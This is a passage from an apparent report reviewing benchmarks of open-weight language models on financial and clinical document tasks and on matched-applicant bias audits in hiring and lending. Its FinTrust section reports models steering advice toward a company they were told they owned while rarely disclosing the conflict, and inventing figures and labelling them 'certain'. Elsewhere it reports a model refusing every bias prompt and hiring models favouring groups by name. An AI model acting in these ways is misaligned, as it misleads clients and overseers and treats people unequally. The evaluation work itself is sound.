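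CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI, and a ratio doesn't show how often the problem would affect a bank's questions. Most questions about a loan or a contract don't involve these subjects, but country-risk and due-diligence work often does. An analyst might ask about the chance of conflict over Taiwan, the independence of Chinese courts, or a supplier's links to forced labour in Xinjiang. US law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars their import unless the importer proves otherwise. If a model leaves such a link out of a supplier report, the importer may not learn of it until customs officers stop the shipment.

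CAISI tested answers to political questions, not due-diligence reports, so the size of this risk is unknown. A bank can estimate it by asking the model a few dozen questions with documented answers, in each language its analysts use, and comparing the replies with those of a model from another country.

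## Tests on supplied documents and professional tasks

When a model summarises a loan file or a set of ward notes, the facts are in its prompt, so tests look for faithfulness errors, which are claims the source does not support. Researchers split the answer into separate claims, check each one against the source, and calculate the proportion that are unsupported. Human checking is slow, so most studies use another language model, known as a judge.

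### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The result depends heavily on what counts as support. In an invented set of ward notes, a woman of 74 has been breathless on stairs for two weeks and both her ankles are swollen. The team starts furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, at 40 mg daily, and by day three she is breathing more easily. A model's discharge letter makes four claims about her.

| Claim in the letter | Strict scorer | Clinician |
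|---|---|---|
| Furosemide 40 mg daily started | Supported | Supported |
| Exertional dyspnoea for two weeks | Unsupported: the term is not in the notes | Supported: it means breathlessness on effort |
| Diagnosis: heart failure | Unsupported: nobody named it | Supported: the symptoms and the response to the drug fit |
| No known drug allergies | Unsupported | Unsupported: the notes don't mention allergies |

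For the same letter, the strict scorer reports an error rate of 75% and the clinician reports 25%. Clinicians can also disagree. Kidney disease can cause the same symptoms, so a more cautious doctor might accept "probable heart failure" but not "heart failure" without the qualifier.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured this effect on notes that a language model wrote from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. They work at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. A judge that accepted only explicit statements flagged 35.2% of claims as hallucinations on average. A second judge accepted synonyms and reasonable inferences, and could look up terms in medical databases. It flagged 9.1% on the same notes, about three-quarters fewer than the first judge and close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

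Similar averages don't prove that the lenient judge and the humans flagged the same claims, and a lenient standard can accept unsupported ones. The study accepts "alert, in no acute distress" as standard wording for a patient with normal vital signs, but the sample conversation contains no vital signs. The sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the patient had said only how many years he smoked, not how much. The study's rates show that scoring affects the results, but they can't be attributed to open-weight models because the study doesn't name the model that wrote the notes.

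### An early comparison of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma

In *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT* (2024), Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues at the data company Innodata built fourteen datasets for business tasks. They tested open-weight models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and, for comparison, OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. As a baseline, they used a program that always gives the most common answer.

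The three model families failed in different ways. One dataset mixed school maths problems with questions that need web browsing or other tools, and the model had to judge whether it could solve each one. GPT scored 0.97 and Mistral 0.76, while Llama 2 and Gemma scored 0.55, the same as the floor. Llama 2 was slightly ahead at checking news summaries against the original article, but it scored 0.70 on one of the task's three datasets, below the floor of 0.86. Mistral often failed to refuse offensive content when told to. Gemma had the best score of the three on prompts about bias, but only because it refused to answer every one. On the finance prompts, which were longer and harder, Mistral scored 0.18 and GPT only 0.27.

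Some of these failures were formatting errors. The scoring compared each answer with an expected wording, and Nadeau and colleagues note that Gemma often gave the right answer in the wrong form. This probably explains why Gemma scored 0.01 on a dataset where always replying "Good" scored 0.86.

Later benchmarks use company filings instead of news items, accept different ways of writing the same number, and record the type of error. They also cover newer and larger models.

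### FAITH: restoring figures in annual reports

Many figures in the prose of annual reports also appear in the reports' tables or can be calculated from them. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use this overlap to make test questions automatically. They blank out a figure in a sentence and ask the model to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The main set has 2,406 figures from 453 S&P 500 companies. It includes a figure only if three proprietary models agree that the report contains enough information to find it. Finance experts labelled a smaller set of 300 figures from nine companies by hand.

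The table shows the percentage of figures that each model restored correctly. A lookup means copying one cell of a table. A comparison means a calculation on one measure, such as the growth in revenue since last year.

| Model | Expert-labelled set | Lookups in that set | Comparisons in that set | Main set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (proprietary) | 93.0 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 | 80.7 | 34.5 | 73.9 |
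| Mistral Small 24B | 63.7 | 77.8 | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.0 | 66.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.3 | 45.7 | 20.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 35.3 | 6.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3 | 24.5 | 10.3 | 30.6 |

On the expert-labelled set, every open-weight model did much worse on questions that required calculation. The main set doesn't show this pattern, perhaps because each question's type was decided by a vote among the models that had answered it correctly.

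The open-weight scores also changed unexpectedly between the two sets. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 56% to 37%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27% to 47.5% and overtook it. The larger model gave the right unit for 95% of figures in the expert-labelled set but only 43% in the main set. Some of the change probably comes from how it formatted its answers, since it is unlikely to have lost the ability to read units. The ranking of the open-weight models is therefore uncertain, but all of them scored well below the best proprietary models.

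Scale errors are among the most common mistakes. In these, a model finds the right number but omits its magnitude, writing "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting only these errors would raise Llama 3.3 70B's score on the main set from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Other errors come from using the wrong method. In one report, the researchers blanked out the $20.2 million that a property fund paid for 90% of a venture. The venture bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, and the table showed that the fund's 18.1% share of the centre's mortgage was $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage was about $40 million. That left about $22 million of equity, 90% of which is roughly the blanked-out price. Of the 16 models, only the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. Two other proprietary models took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, a plausible figure that ignores the debt.

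Spreadsheets modelled on those of private equity funds are harder still. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested only proprietary models on them. The best model answered 82.4% of questions correctly, and average accuracy on the largest spreadsheet was 48.6%.

### Fin-RATE: comparing companies and years

Analysts also have to compare companies and follow them over time. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws 7,500 questions from 2,472 filings that 43 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. In the main test, each model receives the passages it needs, so it doesn't have to search for them.

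Three language models judged the answers. An answer was correct if it was accurate and complete, partial if it was sound but left something out, and incorrect if it contained a factual error or contradiction. Off-topic and empty answers counted as failures. The table gives the percentages of correct and incorrect answers, calculated from the published counts.

| | One passage: correct / incorrect | Comparing companies: correct / incorrect | Across years: correct / incorrect |
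|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4 / 0.7 | 82.7 / 2.5 | 85.9 / 1.6 |
| GPT-5 with web search (proprietary) | 43.0 / 15.4 | 43.6 / 28.6 | 43.5 / 23.7 |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5 / 17.8 | 3.3 / 59.9 | 9.7 / 62.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5 / 19.9 | 2.4 / 60.2 | 10.2 / 76.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 / 17.6 | 13.5 / 31.6 | 19.7 / 31.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.9 / 22.5 | 4.3 / 47.0 | 11.1 / 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.2 / 16.8 | 12.7 / 37.3 | 16.0 / 27.3 |

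A model can score low for correctness without making many false statements. DeepSeek-V3.2 was fully correct on only a fifth of the single-passage questions, but it was incorrect about as rarely as Fin-R1. Most of its answers were sound but incomplete. The incorrect column is therefore also useful to a bank that cares mainly about false statements.

Fin-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model further trained on financial material, beat every other model, including GPT-5, on single passages but was correct on only 3% of comparisons between companies. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low score on comparisons to training on one document at a time, which teaches a model to fill gaps with familiar financial patterns. As in NitiBench+, having the right text did not ensure correct answers, and every open-weight model got less than 14% of the company comparisons fully right.

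When comparing companies, models often invented a difference or attributed one company's facts to another. One model attributed another firm's improvement in liquidity to the water company Cadiz. When asked about several years, models often summarised each year instead of describing the trend, or attached figures to the wrong years. One model found the correct figures of 70% and 65% but swapped their years. A reviewer who checked only that both numbers appear in the filings would miss this error.

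Models did worse when a search system chose the passages. On 500 questions of each type, every model scored below 27% on every type. Using the best search method for each type, Qwen3-235B correctly answered 24% of single-passage questions and 4% of company comparisons. The search caused much of the problem. For company comparisons, even the best method's top ten results contained fewer than 10% of the passages needed. A bank should therefore check what text the model received before attributing a bad answer to the model.

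### FinTrust: missing figures, fairness and duties to clients

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FINTRUST*, tested eleven models on 15,680 items that cover several kinds of trustworthiness. Four of the models are proprietary and seven are open-weight, including three trained further for finance.

In one test, researchers removed the relevant figures from 1,000 financial questions, so the only correct response was to abstain. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-235B invented an answer 18% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 21%, DeepSeek-R1 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 39%. The proprietary models had no clear advantage, with rates from 19% to 37%. The models also had to label their answers as certain or uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick labelled almost all of their invented answers "certain", so a bank can't rely on these labels to catch such answers.

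On 800 calculations from financial documents, the four general open-weight models were right 48% to 59% of the time, the proprietary models 61% to 64%, and Fin-R1 32%.

To test fairness to individuals, the researchers had the models predict whether applicants in a German credit dataset would default, then changed details such as age, sex and race. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, both small finance models, gave the most accurate and stable predictions, while Llama 4's predictions often changed. Hu and colleagues suggest that models that reason at length can give personal details too much weight.

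To test fairness between industries, the researchers had models choose "buy" or "sell" for companies in the Russell 3000 share index. They measured the gap between industries with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two industries' average scores by the typical spread within them. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest average gap, 0.17, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had gaps of 1.10 and 1.18. These figures are not fully comparable, and some of the difference may come from the method. The researchers used the probability that a model gave to each word where this was available, and counted "buy" answers where it was not.

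The models did worst on duties to clients. A financial adviser with a fiduciary duty must put the client's interests first and disclose conflicts of interest. The researchers gave each model share prices and social media posts about two companies, one whose shares later rose and one whose shares later fell. They added an instruction that linked the model to one of the companies through ownership. When the link was to the falling company, most models shifted towards recommending it. The models seldom mentioned the link. DianJin-R1 did so most often, in 14% of cases, compared with 4.7% for DeepSeek-V3, 1.5% for Llama 4 and 0.5% for Fin-R1. Telling the models to be transparent made their recommendations worse.

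A bank that puts its own products in an advice tool's standing instructions creates a similar conflict. It should add the disclosure itself instead of relying on the model to include it.

### Clinical summaries

Meditron-7B is a small open-weight model from 2023 that its developers trained further on medical text. In *CuraView*, Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026) had it write discharge summaries for 25 patients. An automatic detector built on Qwen3-14B compared each sentence with the patient's records and flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%). Ye and colleagues call this figure a screening estimate because the detector, not physicians, made the judgements.

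The detector labelled 38 of the 45 sentences it flagged as invented facts, meaning that it found nothing in the records to support them. In an earlier test on errors that the researchers had planted, about 81% of its flags were right overall, but its F1 score for invented facts was only 0.11. This score combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector also flagged a true statement about intravenous fluids because the procedure records did not list the treatment separately. The other seven flags, for statements that conflicted with the records, amount to 4.5% of all the sentences.

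Studies with human reviewers have found much lower rates. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and judged 1.47% to be hallucinations, 44% of them serious. The omission rate was 3.45%. Ye and colleagues also cite a study in which model-written discharge summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in those written by physicians. Both studies used versions of OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.

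Meditron's rate is about twenty times the rate in the clinician study, but the models, documents and scorers all differ, so comparing the two rates can't establish how much worse an open-weight model would be than GPT-4 on the same notes with the same reviewers.

Models still make factual errors after further training on the task. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examines summaries of reports on thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. Four models, including Mistral-7B and BioMistral-7B, had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Errors about which side the vessel was on made up 45% of the hallucinations, and errors about which vessel the surgeons had reopened another 31%. One summary described a successful operation as unsuccessful.

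### What the scores leave out

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the document. FAITH uses public filings from 2024, and models released in 2025 may have been trained on them. The questions on company revenue showed that models can recall many such figures without a document. Hu and colleagues suspect that Fin-R1 did well on part of their benchmark because its training data overlapped with the test. No developer has trained on a bank's private loan files, so models could perform worse on them. The bank can check by blanking out figures in its own files and asking the model to restore them, as FAITH does.

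Machine graders also make mistakes. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six open-weight judges with radiologists. Agreement between the judges and the radiologists on hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges missed real errors and reported ones that did not exist. In FinSheet-Bench, two proprietary graders disagreed on 161 of 2,332 answers, which people had to settle. Researchers are developing better automatic detectors, with test sets such as PHANTOM to measure them.

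False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. If a model makes errors in 2% of sentences, a grader that catches all of them but flags 5% of the correct sentences will give an error rate of about 7%. In Fin-RATE, all three graders were among the models tested, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also drafted the questions. That model did not score especially well, so any bias in its favour was probably small.

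Finally, an error rate counts every mistake equally, whether it is a wrong admission date or a wrong dose of a blood thinner. Harm also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. A credit officer would probably spot revenue of "$150" for a listed company, but a profit margin from the wrong year looks normal and could be used in the lending decision.

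## Hiring experiments with matched applicants

Economists used matched applicants to study employers long before researchers used them to study language models. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, each under a distinctively White or Black name. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base callback rate of 6.5%.

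In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) scaled the experiment up to more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied greatly between firms, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Men and women had similar reply rates on average, but only because some firms favoured women and others favoured men, according to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL.

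A biased model can harm more applicants than a single biased employer because many employers can use the same model. Models are also easier to test than employers. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so field researchers have to vary other details too. A model doesn't retain information between separate requests, so researchers can submit two résumés that differ only in the name.

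### Résumé retrieval in 2024

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. A screening system can use these lists to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. An early study of open-weight models, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B on this task. The study put different names on 554 résumés from nine occupations, selected the 10% that best matched each job description, and checked whether any group was over-represented.

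White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages are shares of statistical tests, not the rates at which the models chose applicants. Black men did worst, losing to White men in all 27 tests.

The White names in these tests were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of web text as the Black names, which is roughly the ratio of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models were therefore responding partly to how common a name was. A real applicant pool has the same imbalance, so the original result may be closer to what applicants would experience, but it is weak evidence that the models reacted to race itself.

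### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues applied the field method to 14 chat models, seven of them open-weight. They took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged every applicant separately.

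GPT-3.5-turbo, a proprietary model from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 pairs. In 953 of these discordant pairs it called back only the White-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the imbalance. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either applicant. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the test statistic is

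χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

When names make no difference, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For the invented lender in the first section, with 40 discordant pairs one way and 20 the other, it is 19² / 60, or about 6, which is also significant but much weaker evidence.

The test treats the pairs as independent, although four pairs share each advert. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole adverts 2,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. They compare the model's gap with a human gap of 1.6 points, which they attribute to Kline and colleagues. However, Kline and colleagues' abstract reports a gap of 2.1 points, which is about the same as the model's.

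The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-turbo and the open-weight models. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. The gender test used 48,048 pairs.

| Model | Callback rate | Race gap, points | Only White-named called back | Only Black-named called back | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (proprietary) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
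| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap of all 14 models. Out of 1,000 equally qualified applicants of each race, it would call back about 30 more with Black names. GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma had smaller gaps in the same direction, all statistically significant. Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b had no detectable race gap, and their 95% intervals rule out one larger than about half a percentage point in either direction. On gender, every open-weight model favoured women, although Gemma's gap was not statistically significant after correcting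 for testing 13 models.

A model's gap depends on how many pairs it splits and how often those splits favour one group. Gemma favoured the Black name in 65% of the pairs it split, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 60%. Gemma's gap is still much smaller because it split only 2% of its pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B split 15%.

A gap near zero can therefore come from a stable model or an erratic one. Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b both had a net difference of 39 pairs, but Llama-3.3-70B split 895 pairs and gpt-oss-120b split 2,803. At gpt-oss-120b's callback rate of 13%, when at least one applicant in a pair got a callback, the other was rejected about six times in ten, even though neither race gained. Some of these splits may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues used the least random setting but did not send identical prompts twice to measure how often the outcome changed by chance. Random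 changes push about as many pairs one way as the other, so they add split pairs without creating a gap.

The callback rate for gpt-oss-120b was 13% in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a firm should be cautious about choosing this model because of its race result.

None of the open-weight models has a gap in selection rates large enough to fail the four-fifths rule, which uses a threshold ratio of 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B selects about 40.5% of applicants with White names and 43.5% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku, a proprietary model from 2024, would narrowly fail on gender, with selection rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women. Title VII also protects White and male applicants, so a gap against them is still a legal risk.

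Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias reversed between model generations, and suggest that developers' later training against discrimination caused the change. But only one of the 14 models predates 2024, and it is proprietary, so the study can't show whether older open-weight models favoured White names. It also doesn't compare any model before and after this training. Meta released the two Llama models four months apart, yet one had the largest gap and the other had no detectable gap, so release date is a poor guide to a particular model's behaviour.

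### Choosing between a man and a woman

Some tests make a model choose between two applicants, so it can treat them equally only by refusing to choose. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested six open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters this way, using 332,044 real adverts from an Indian government job portal. For each advert, the model had to say which of two equally qualified applicants, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. The researchers then repeated the test with the titles in reverse order.

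| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman, order reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

In the original order, the models chose the woman between 1.4% and 87.3% of the time, but part of that variation came from the applicants' position rather than their gender. Ministral looks extremely biased against women in one order and against men in the other, because it almost always chose the applicant in the same position. Averaging the two orders removes most of this effect. Qwen still strongly favoured men, and Gemma, Llama-3 and Granite still favoured women. Position effects are also a problem in other studies. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites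 a preregistered audit in which order preferences and ties were as large as the demographic effects being measured.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi studied Llama-3.1-8B most closely because it was the most balanced of the models whose answers did not depend on order. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of jobs in personal care and service. About 2% of the adverts stated a preference for one sex, and the model usually followed it, picking the man for 87% of the adverts that specified men and the woman for 90% of those that specified women. An employer in a country that bans such preferences can't rely on the model to ignore them. The differences between occupations remained when the researchers excluded these adverts.

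Men and women can get equal numbers of interviews but for very different jobs. To test for this, the researchers used the probabilities behind each model's answers to set a cut-off at which it chose women for exactly half of the adverts. They then compared the wages in the adverts where it chose women with those where it chose men. They report the differences in log points, which are close to percentages only when the differences are small.

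The jobs for which Ministral chose women paid 84 log points less, or about 57%. The gap was about 48% for Gemma, 13% for Qwen, and 9% for Granite and Llama-3.1. The jobs for which Llama-3 chose women paid about 16% more. An audit that counted only callbacks would give all six models a perfect score at this cut-off.

The wage results cover only the 36% of adverts that stated a salary. The wage gap in Llama-3.1's original answers disappeared once the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state. The gap therefore came from the kinds of jobs for which the model chose women. This pattern is hard to detect by testing one vacancy at a time.

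### The wording of the advert

Job adverts can change how a model treats applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested this with six small open-weight models: Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model acted as a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's sex or race and gave no other background.

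For the gender test, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 "agentic" adverts, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 "communal" ones, with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the agentic adverts and 7.53 for the communal ones, a significant difference. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that chance could explain.

Women scored 0.13 points below men on agentic adverts and 0.42 points above them on communal adverts. The models therefore favoured women for communal jobs more than they penalised them for agentic ones, although the researchers describe the result as a penalty for women on agentic adverts. The researchers also tested the change in scores for each sex separately, but did not test whether women's scores changed significantly more than men's.

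The job titles differed too, from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the occupation might have affected the scores. The researchers then gave the models only the descriptions or only the titles. The difference for women was still 0.69 points with descriptions alone, but was no longer significant with titles alone. An employer could therefore change the scores by rewriting an advert without changing the job.

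The race test used two adverts with the same title for each of 20 jobs. One used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from under-represented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which sociologists have linked to the exclusion of minority candidates in elite hiring.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Fall |
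|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |

When the wording changed from inclusive to "cultural fit", Black candidates' scores fell more than twice as far as White candidates', but they started higher and remained slightly higher on average. Most of the larger fall was the loss of an advantage that the inclusive wording had given Black candidates. Mistral, however, scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones with the "cultural fit" wording, so averaging across models hides the one whose behaviour most resembles traditional discrimination.

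Kitahara and Yamaguchi also tested how much of the change depended on the racial label, using a different task in which the model played a job seeker and rated its interest in each advert. The "cultural fit" wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when race was marked "not specified", by 0.68 for White job seekers, by 1.08 for Asian American, by 1.25 for Hispanic American and by 1.60 for Black. The label "Black" therefore added about 0.87 points to the fall, while "White" added nothing.

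This is good evidence that the models reacted to the labels, but it doesn't show that removing the labels would make hiring fair, since proxies for them would remain. The researchers did not repeat the check for the recruiter's scores. They also acknowledge that explicit labels and nearly empty profiles probably make the effects larger than they would be with full résumés, which give the model relevant qualifications to use.

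### Salary estimates

Bias can also affect pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. For every version, three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) and two proprietary ones (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini) estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert trained in fairness.

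All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles, by 2.0% to 2.8% for the open-weight models and 1.0% to 1.4% for the proprietary ones. The models ran with somewhat different settings, which may account for some of the difference between the two groups. Giving the models the role of a fairness-trained expert did not reliably narrow the gap between male and female versions. Racial differences were much less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter's role, DeepSeek had significant differences in 16 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, and Llama had none.

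The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but their descriptions differed as well as their names. A female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The main result therefore can't show whether the models reacted to gender or to these descriptions.

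To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and made four versions of each, combining a male or female header (the name, title and pronouns) with male-coded or female-coded descriptions. The table shows the percentage by which each change raised the salary estimate. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Model and role | Male header | Male-coded description | Both |
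|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary), recruiter | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary), senior expert | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |

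When DeepSeek acted as a recruiter, the header accounted for 1.47 points of the 2.50-point gap, or 59%. The header's share was 36% for Llama and 32% for Mistral. In the expert role, the header had a significant effect only for Llama, where it accounted for 54% of the gap. These shares are approximate because they are based on 300 résumés.

The effects of the header and the description call for different responses. A header gives no information about ability, so the $900 to $1,200 a year it added in the three open-weight recruiter cases is unequal treatment. A model might have a legitimate reason to estimate higher pay for a technical lead than for a people manager, but people tend to describe women in communal terms and men in agentic ones, so the description also works as a proxy for gender. Removing names from résumés would not close that part of the gap.

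The recommendations used more words for warmth to describe women and more words for assertiveness to describe men. Most of this difference came from the models repeating descriptions that the researchers had inserted. When the researchers removed the inserted words from both versions, the differences shrank sharply, although DeepSeek, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, kept 70% of its difference in warmth. The header alone rarely had a detectable effect on the wording. The job suggestions differed little, but the models put a management job at the top of the list 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

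### Why the measures disagree

The same model can favour different groups in its callbacks, scores, salaries and wording. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B called back women slightly more often than men when it judged each applicant alone. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made the same model choose between a man and a woman, it chose the man 59% of the time. The two studies used adverts from different countries, but they also asked the model different questions. A model that judges applicants separately can accept both, so its preference affects the result only when one of them is near the borderline. A model that must choose between them has to reject one for every advert, so even a slight preference affects the result.

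A score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision. Roy and colleagues gave four open-weight models 210 résumés with known qualifications added or removed. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. A name that lowered scores by several points could also leave every decision unchanged. But a small drop in score can change many decisions. If an employer's cut-off is 70 and a tenth of applicants score exactly 70, a name that lowers scores by one point reduces the callback rate by 10 percentage points.

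Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect when they put surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes on résumés. Scores within individual pairs still differed widely. After the researchers removed two qualifications, gpt-oss-120b scored one applicant 55 and another 78, although only their surnames differed. They picked this example after seeing the results, and other pairs went the opposite way, so it is evidence of unstable scoring rather than of caste bias.

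Estimating a salary is a different task from deciding whether to interview someone. Interview decisions resemble the cases that developers probably have in mind when they train models not to discriminate. A salary estimate is a prediction about a labour market in which men earn more, and a model can reproduce that pattern without treating it as a judgement about the applicant. This would explain how DeepSeek models can favour women for interviews in one study and estimate higher pay for men in another. It would also fit the finding by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, that models favoured Black and female candidates for interviews. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and Keita and colleagues did not ask their models for interview decisions.

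Averages can also hide differences within a single measure. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had the proprietary Gemini 2.0 Flash score invented freelancers against project descriptions, with each detail varied independently. The average differences between groups were minimal, but the model weighted the same signals of competence differently depending on the freelancer's apparent gender and ethnicity. If extra experience raises men's scores more than women's, for example, women may score lower than men among senior candidates and higher among junior ones, with no difference overall. A test that uses applicants at only one level would miss this. An employer hiring for senior jobs therefore needs matched pairs of senior applicants, compared on the same output it will use to make the decision.

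## Lending and medical experiments with matched cases

A mortgage file shows where the property is, which can be a proxy for race because many American neighbourhoods are still segregated. Patient notes often state race and sex directly, along with details such as housing and insurance. Researchers have run matched-case audits of language models using both kinds of record. Most mortgage audits found gaps that disadvantage minority applicants, while the medical audits' results on race conflict.

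### Early mortgage tests on GPT-4

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues added a race and a credit score to real US mortgage applications and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo, a proprietary OpenAI model. The model recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for White applicants with otherwise identical applications. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a White applicant to have the same chance of approval. The gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores.

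Gaps also appeared when the only cue was the borrower's name or city, and eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

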